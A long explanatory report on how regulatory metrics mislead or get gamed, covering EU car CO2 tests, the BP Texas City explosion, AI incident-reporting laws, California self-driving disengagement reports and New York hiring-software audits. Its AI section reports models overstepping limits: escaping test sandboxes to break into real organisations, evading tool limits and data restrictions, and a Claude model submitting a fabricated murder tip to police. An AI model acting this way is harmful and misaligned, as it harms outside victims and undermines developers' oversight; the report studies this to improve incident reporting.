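The new test made the official figures much more accurate at first. Díaz and colleagues calculate that for new cars in 2018, the gap was 30 percent under the old test and about 8 percent under the new one. The gap shrank because the measurement changed, not because the cars were cleaner. It then widened again, to about 12 percent in 2023. These figures come from fuel records that German drivers keep online, mostly for private cars. The on-board meters, which also cover company cars, show a larger gap that rose from 18 to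 19 percent between 2021 and 2023.

Between 2018 and 2023, the official average CO2 emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent, while the estimated real average fell by only 15 percent. Almost all of the real reduction came from sales of electric cars. Excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the official average still fell by 16 percent, but the estimated real average fell by only 1 percent. These figures don't show whether the road tests reduced NOx, a different pollutant covered by different rules.

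Plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge, have the largest gap. They emitted 265 percent more CO2 than their official figures in 2021 and 401 percent more, or about five times the official amount, in 2023. Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the official calculation, which assumes that people drive on battery power much more than they do. So the indicator was poor from the start, and carmakers benefit because each plug-in hybrid they sell lowers their official average by more than it should.

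The EU plans to correct that assumption further in 2027. T&E, a campaign group that supports the correction, reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that carmakers were lobbying in 2026 to cancel it. By T&E's figures, cars from 2024 emit 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test.

Europe therefore has millions of meters measuring a physical quantity, but a carmaker's CO2 target still depends on the laboratory figure. The Commission has to assess whether to adjust manufacturers' results from 2030 for the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions, and Díaz and colleagues argue that it could start in 2027. The meter readings would then have some effect on whether carmakers meet their targets, but they would also become a target themselves. Because manufacturers install the meters and collect much of the data, regulators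 would also need an independent way to check the readings.

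## Injury rates at the Texas City refinery and incident reports in AI law

Unlike Volkswagen's false emissions figures, the low injury rate at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, reflected a real improvement. An inquiry later accepted that BP had made its workers safer from everyday accidents. But on March 23, 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had treated the injury rate as evidence about the risk of such an explosion, which the rate didn't measure.

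Incident counts collected under AI reporting laws can mislead in a similar way, because they depend on which events qualify as incidents and on whether anyone notices those events and tells the authorities.

### How the tower overflowed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the day in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it without letting any out, because one of them had closed the outlet valve.

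The gauge that should have warned them covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The display had also suggested that the level was falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. (Staff had reported problems with the gauge before the restart.)

The liquid then spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a drum with a stack that was open to the air and had no flare to burn off the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some of which BP had put as close as 121 feet from the drum.

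### What the injury rate left out

The standard American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees each year, excluding deaths. BP's own version included deaths but gave each one the same weight as an injury such as a badly sprained ankle. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died at the refinery.

The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, explained that such figures reflect personal safety, meaning slips, falls and vehicle accidents, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Process safety, by contrast, is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Handrails and seat belts lower the injury rate without preventing a tower from overfilling.

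The refinery had many warnings about process safety. There had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and in most restarts the liquid in the tower had risen too high. Neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, investigated these events. A vapour cloud that drifts away without igniting hurts nobody, so it does not change the injury rate.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that safety campaigns, goals and rewards at BP's Texas City refinery focused on personal safety metrics and workers' behaviour. Bonuses under the refinery's variable pay plan depended partly on its recordable injury rate. Preventing falls was worthwhile, and the bonuses gave managers a financial reason to do it, but the injury rate gave them no reason to replace an obsolete stack.

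At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine the company's five American refineries. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal).

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high, which drew attention away from rarer and larger accidents. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. After the explosion it found 301 egregious, wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, at the time the largest fine in its history. OSHA had the legal power to look for these violations earlier, but its use of injury rates directed inspections to other workplaces.

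The injury rate was only part of the problem. Surveys and audits had identified deep-seated safety problems, and one of the key risks recorded for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". BP still set a target of cutting the budget by 25 percent that year, as it had in 1999. Its managers had better evidence than the injury rate but did too little about it, and the rate gave them a reassuring figure to set against the bad news.

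The case fits Campbell's second law better than his first. The Board's main findings don't suggest that the refinery faked its injury rate, but the rate drew effort towards the accidents it counted. However, the Board found that some staff feared retaliation if they reported safety problems. That fear would have made reporting unreliable even if BP had chosen a better measure.

### Counting leaks and near misses

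The Baker panel recommended using both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as fires. A leading indicator, such as the share of alarm tests done on time, tracks the condition of the safeguards before a failure.

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a standard set of such indicators, known as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers:

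- **Tier 1** counts the most serious releases of material, such as those that kill someone, cause a costly fire or exceed a set quantity in an hour.
- **Tier 2** counts smaller releases.
- **Tier 3** covers near misses, including occasions when equipment goes beyond its safe limits or a safety system has to step in.
- **Tier 4** measures routine work, such as maintenance and training.

Under this scheme, the high liquid levels during earlier restarts would probably have counted in Tier 3, years before anyone died. But companies publish figures only for the top two tiers and keep the rest mainly for their own use. Serious releases are so rare that a single refinery may go years without one through either care or luck. Near misses happen often enough to show a trend, and their figures would give the earliest warning. Those figures are also the easiest to suppress, because outsiders seldom see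 near misses and the count depends on staff being willing to record them.

By 2025 the Board had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after the explosion, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). That figure measures responses to the Board's advice, not how much safer refineries have become.

### What AI developers have to report

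California, New York and the EU all include incident reporting in their AI rules. The EU has two sets of duties, one for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | Position in December 2026 |
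|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | Little effect until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duty since August 2026 |
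| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Under the Code, developers should also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports.

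California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower. Theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model qualify only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, meaning the risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's.

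Most of these definitions resemble Tier 1, because they require serious harm. As an exception, California requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape controls or monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Otherwise, repeated failures that cause no serious harm can go unreported, even if they are warning signs like a refinery tower overfilling at every restart.

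None of these laws has yet produced enough official figures to show a trend. California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Until then, the public must rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI, for example, published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Companies decide what to include, so that number can't be used to judge whether OpenAI's models behave better or worse than another company's.

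### When the count falls and incidents rise

Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year and companies report half of them, so the regulator counts 50. The next year 150 incidents occur, but companies report only 30 percent, so the regulator counts 45. The count has fallen by 10 percent even though incidents have risen by 50 percent.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
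| Year 2 | 150 | 30% | 45 |

With 150 incidents, the reported count falls whenever companies report less than a third of them. This can happen without a cover-up, because companies can report only what they find. The share of incidents reported is the share they discover multiplied by the share of discoveries they pass on. If they discover 60 percent and report half of those, the regulator hears of 30 percent. Reporting could fall to that level if companies monitored less closely, or if they read the definition of an incident more narrowly as their lawyers learned the rules.

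A regulator that adjusts its rules in small steps will take the fall from 50 to 45 as a sign that the rules work. It may then relax them or praise the companies with the lowest counts. Either response gives companies another reason to report less.

A second source of information can expose the error. Suppose journalists and victims, working separately from the companies, discover 30 of the second year's incidents, and the companies had reported nine of those 30. This suggests that the companies report 30 percent of incidents, so their 45 reports imply about 150 incidents in all. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover incidents the companies reported and incidents they didn't. In practice, companies are probably most willing to report what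 outsiders will discover anyway, which would make the estimate too low, though still better than 45.

### A false tip in a spam folder

In 2026 Anthropic published findings about its model Claude that show how much the number of known incidents depends on searching for them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

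That search missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

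A chart of known incidents would show zero until late July and four in August, although the first incident happened in January. The count rose because the company searched its old tests, and a company that had never done so would still have a count of zero.

A further report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on October 9 and covers cases that the company considered much less severe. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

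One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an invented witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

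Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the delay to the order of the review, which left tests that seemed less risky until last. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7. The company's report gives the date as October 8 and says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete. The police then found the tip in their records, where the system had marked it as spam. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

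The AI laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody died or suffered serious harm and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. If the tip had qualified, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline with six days to spare, even though the tip had been in police records for 81 days, because that deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, which leaves room to argue about when a review is finished. Neither deadline covers the 72 days before discovery, which made up most of the delay.

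The police did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and the two hacked organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed them either. This is a problem for the cross-check with journalists and victims, which works only when some victims know that an AI system affected them.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's disclosure brought it a public rebuke and national news coverage. In a security test in May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies, and Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. But Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had published its own incident. Published reports can therefore lead other companies to find more incidents, and a regulator would lose this benefit if it kept every report secret.

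### Why aviation welcomes more reports

American aviation can publish reports without exposing the people who make them. In December 1974, a passenger jet descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

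The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, is meant to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, then issues alerts and publishes the accounts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate aviation, pays for the system but agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

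Under these terms, an increase in reports may be good news, because it can mean that people trust the system more and that the FAA is learning about hazards that already existed. For the same reason, NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs.

An increase in reported incidents can still mean more danger. In 2010, the FAA recorded about 50% more errors by air traffic controllers than in 2009, and attributed much of the rise to a new confidential reporting programme. The Transportation Department's inspector general was not persuaded, because errors had also risen at control centres where computers had been detecting them automatically for years, and better reporting could not easily explain that rise. California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

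AI law has adopted only part of this arrangement. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Reports go to the emergency office, while the attorney general brings the penalties. But that office may share reports with other parts of the government, and the law can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a candid report could supply the evidence for such a case. California has no equivalent of the pilot's protection for honest mistakes, and it does not require developers to report most near misses, which make up most of what NASA collects.

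## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California has tried something close to near-miss reporting for one kind of AI. Under rules dating from 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads had to report each "disengagement", roughly an occasion when the software gave up control of the car or a human took over. Journalists used the reports to rank the companies. In April 2026 the state replaced the reports with a set of new measures.

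### What companies had to file

Most test cars carry a safety driver who takes over when necessary. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when safety required the driver to take control immediately. Taking over to drive back to the garage after the day's testing did not count.

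Each annual report covered December through November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, who or what initiated it, and a plain description of the cause. It also gave the number of miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports but warned against using them to compare companies. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the reports excluded simulations, private roads and testing in other states. They also excluded commercial services, which became a significant omission. Companies reported about 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's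 *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### How the number became a ranking

Since the reports gave both miles and disengagements, anyone could calculate miles per disengagement. The trade press covered each year's release as a contest, as in Crowe's (2021) *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. Companies also publicized their figures when they were favorable. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* notes that Waymo announced on its blog that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000.

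Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, calls this a "horse race" in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*. He finds it hard to blame people for it, because secretive companies left no other public measure of their progress. He also suggests that a company's next round of funding might depend on its figure, but gives no example of an investor who used it that way.

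The number of disengagements became a target because companies' reputations depended on it, even though the rule set no limit and offered no reward for a low number.

### Better numbers without safer cars

A company could increase its average miles per disengagement by driving more on easier roads. Suppose its cars disengage once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on freeways. In the first year it drives 10,000 miles on each and has 11 disengagements, or about one every 1,800 miles. The next year it again drives 10,000 miles in the city but 90,000 on freeways. It has 19 disengagements, or about one every 5,300 miles, so its average has almost tripled with the same cars.

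The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, said that to look good he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and his real testing elsewhere. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, accused companies of already doing something similar by planning demonstration routes that avoided cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements. Vogt knew the industry from the inside, but he was also defending a company that tested on the difficult streets of San Francisco.

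The definition left room for judgement too, because somebody had to decide whether safety had required the driver to take over. Koopman imagines a company that simulates each case afterwards and reports only those in which the car would have hit something. Leaving out a case seems reasonable if the car would have missed a pedestrian by 10 feet, but not if it would have missed by an inch. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* says that some companies reported events nearly identical to ones that others left out.

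The California DMV itself seems to have been unsure what the definition covered. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine ones, but the text of the old rule was narrower.

Koopman worries most about the safety drivers. A company that tells them to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, so the measure penalises the caution that protects other road users. In his example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night with nobody around, and the driver lets it happen because he knows the company wants to report few disengagements. This would be a case of Campbell's second law, because the pressure to keep the number low makes testing more dangerous.

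Instructions to drivers could change the number of disengagements substantially, because drivers initiate most of them. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) cites an analysis of 159,840 Californian disengagements up to 2018, in which human drivers initiated 75 percent. In a later analysis of disengagements from 2022 and 2023, they initiated 86 percent.

Some of these interventions are unnecessary, but a driver can't tell which ones at the time. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a research car for 236 kilometres and examined the data from all 30 disengagements. In six, the driver had been over-cautious and the car had done nothing wrong. Without those six, the distance per disengagement would have been 25 percent longer. But in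 two others, the software lost its connection to the car in the middle of a steering manoeuvre and the car nearly left the road, and a driver under orders to wait might have waited in those cases too.

### How much gaming there was

Koopman's examples are hypothetical, and he says he is not accusing companies of doing these things on purpose. Vogt did accuse other companies, but he was their competitor, and his accusation isn't proof.

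The evidence for inconsistent reporting is much better. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* covers 12 companies that together reported 100,018 disengagements from 2015 to 2022. Apple reported 83,423 of them. Waymo reported 1,181, although by the study's count it had about seven times as many cars. Apple's technology may have been worse, but a gap that wide suggests that the two companies were also counting different things. Overcounting would have hurt Apple's reputation, so it would not be a sign of gaming.

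The same study finds that the average distance between disengagements rose by about 1,100 kilometres a year. Better technology would produce such a rise, but according to the study, nobody outside the companies knows how their reporting policies changed over the period, so technology may not explain all of it.

Waymo's figures show how hard the reports are to interpret. In 2021 its software initiated 107 disengagements for every 100 that drivers initiated, but in 2022 it initiated only four for every 100. The study suggests that Waymo may have improved the software, changed its testing or given drivers stricter criteria for taking over. Stricter criteria would change the count without making the software any better.

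The companies also disliked the measure. Despite its earlier blog post, Waymo tweeted that the figure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to the law firm Fenwick's article *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. The head of another company called the reports "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car was ready for commercial use. Vogt pointed out that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists. Companies prefer not to publish unflattering numbers, but Koopman agreed with their criticism. He wanted California to stop requiring the reports and instead ask for measures of how safely companies test.

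### The 2026 rules

California adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. The State Assembly's briefing sets out the main reports that replace the old one:

| Report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and commercial use |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and commercial use |
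| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Mileage | All miles driven autonomously | Testing and commercial use |

Companies must also send the DMV the crash reports that they already file with the federal government.

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules require companies to test ordinary vehicles for at least 50,000 miles and heavy ones for at least 500,000 with a safety driver, then the same distance again without one before commercial use. These minimums keep out companies with hardly any experience, but a company can still complete much of the distance on easy roads.

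Companies must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The DMV asks for a description of the argument and evidence, but not for all of the evidence itself. It may bring in outside experts to review what it receives. Waymo objected that a description is not a true safety case, but the DMV kept the term. The DMV had said in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that its approach "preserves the self-certification model", in which companies vouch for their own vehicles.

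The DMV said it dropped disengagements because companies were over-reporting routine events with little connection to safety, an argument it accepted from the industry. It did not cite gaming. Koopman worried instead that companies would report too little. A narrower definition helps if companies report too much, but it gives companies tempted to report too little another justification for leaving events out.

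### Whether the new measures are harder to game

The system failure report no longer counts takeovers made just to be safe, so it removes the penalty on cautious drivers. This answers Koopman's main objection. But the company now decides whether each takeover followed a malfunction, and outsiders can't easily check its decision. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), told the DMV that the new term appeared "entirely subjective" and was perhaps even more problematic than the old one.

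Immobilisations are easier for outsiders to see, because a stationary robotaxi blocks traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. A city that records such calls can compare them with a company's reports. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car. SFMTA feared that an operator would not have to report a car that blocked a street for half an hour while waiting for remote advice. Waymo's cars completed their trips after the power cut, so many of their stops might not have counted either.

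Hard braking has a precise numerical definition, which leaves less room for argument. The DMV refused Waymo's request for a threshold of 8 m/s², which Waymo said could cut the number of reports by over 98 percent, but it adopted the 35 mph minimum that Waymo wanted. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco, where most of the state's automated driving had taken place, has almost no streets other than freeways with a speed limit that high. The report will therefore omit most hard braking near pedestrians and cyclists. A company could also tune its software to brake just below the threshold, even when braking harder would be safer.

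The new figures also carry higher stakes than disengagements did. A company that wants to expand its driverless testing must report its system failures, crashes and hard braking from the previous year. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or hours. Such limits suit incremental governance, but by Campbell's first law they also give companies a stronger reason to distort the figures. Companies had 120 days to prepare for the new reports, so there is little data yet to show whether they are distorting them.

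### Crash rates as an alternative

Waymo suggested that experienced companies report how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements and hard braking. The DMV called this a "compelling alternative" but rejected it because small companies drive too little to produce reliable rates and the agency wanted information sooner.

The crash evidence for Waymo is strong. The company's own peer-reviewed research, reported in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* in July 2026, covers more than 220 million driverless miles and finds 94 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than with human drivers. An independent study of four cities by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. Crashes are also harder to hide than disengagements, since the people hit usually know about them, and the police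 and insurers often do too.

Even so, comparing robotaxis with human drivers takes care. The Institute discarded about a quarter of the reported robotaxi crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor for a police report. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and, by itself, would understate Waymo's advantage.

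A company can also mislead regulators about a known crash. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Two years earlier, Crowe's headline had described Cruise and Waymo as the leaders in the field.

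No such comparison is possible for most of Waymo's competitors. The federal government has collected crash reports since 2021 but does not require companies to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Without mileage figures, nobody can tell whether a company with few crashes drives safely or just drives very little. Axios concluded that there was no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

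California's new mileage reports should fill part of this gap within the state. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city so researchers could compare driving in similar conditions, but the DMV left this breakdown out of its revised draft. With only a statewide total, a company could still lower its crash rate by adding easy freeway miles. The Institute wants the federal government to require mileage from every company, and Waymo supports stronger reporting. The industry's association has proposed a national database, but in July 2026 the legislation was stalled in Congress.

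## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use software to choose between job applicants to have it audited for bias every year and to publish the results. The city has no list of these employers, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. California at least knows which companies test self-driving cars, because each of them needs a permit. New York's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), relied mainly on complaints and on the audits that employers posted, and for two years it saw little sign of trouble in either.

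### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or sort people for a job or a promotion. It applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

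The job must also be linked to an office in the city. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening at any stage of hiring, but not software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year.
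- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the results, including where the data came from and how many applicants' race or sex was unknown.
- **Notice.** Applicants who live in the city must receive notice at least 10 business days before the employer uses the tool, though a general notice on its careers page is enough.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. They fall on employers, although most employers rent these tools from software vendors.

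### A ratio with no pass mark

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

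Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

The 0.8 threshold comes from the federal "four-fifths rule", under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The federal agency responsible for equal employment calls this "merely a rule of thumb", but companies still use it. For example, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary of one vendor's bias audit, labels any ratio below 0.8 as a potential adverse impact. So 0.8 can work as a target even though the city never set it.

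Some tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 15 men and 5 women, the selection rates are 15 percent and 5 percent, and the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

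### How pooling hides a disparity

An employer with few applicants cannot calculate a reliable ratio, so the city lets employers that use the same tool combine their data. This can hide what happens at one of them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 150 of 300 | 130 of 300 | 0.87 |

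Employer A's own ratio is far below four-fifths, but the pooled ratio is above it. Pooling also makes Employer B appear to have a small disparity, although it selected men and women equally.

DCWP allows an employer to rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or if it is using the tool for the first time. Employer A meets the first condition, so it can post the 0.87. A third employer that had just bought the tool could post it too, even though the data would include none of its own applicants. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

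Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. Lawful pooling of data from several employers could explain this, but an applicant to JetBlue still learns little from the audit about how JetBlue uses the tool.

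### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices at 391 employers. They found audits at 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices at 13 (about 3 percent).

An audit or notice can be missing for lawful reasons, so Wright and colleagues decline to conclude that about 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have correctly decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send its notices by email. It may also be breaking the law, for example because it has never heard of it or because it had an audit done but didn't publish the results. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't determine how many of the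 rest are violating the law.

The definition of a covered tool makes this worse. An employer that gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions, and experience and an interview 30 percent each, needs an audit. If it gives all three equal weight, it no longer needs one, even though the software is the same. The employer might really rely less on the score after the change, or the change might exist only on paper.

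Employers also have good reasons not to audit their software. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. No federal rule protects employers that publish such figures to comply with a local law. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Campbell on "trapped administrators", who conclude that their own interests depend on preventing or evading research. An employer with doubts about its software is in a similar position and may be safest if it never calculates the ratio.

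### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

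Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the ratios they collected were above 0.8, and suggested that this might be because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied. Gerchick and colleagues counted 13 distinct reports in that collection, with 386 ratios, 96 percent of which were above 0.8. In their own larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures can be consistent because an audit needs only one low ratio to be in the 53 percent, and the earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

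Even a high ratio may be unreliable, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half the men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the women's rate rises to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for men.

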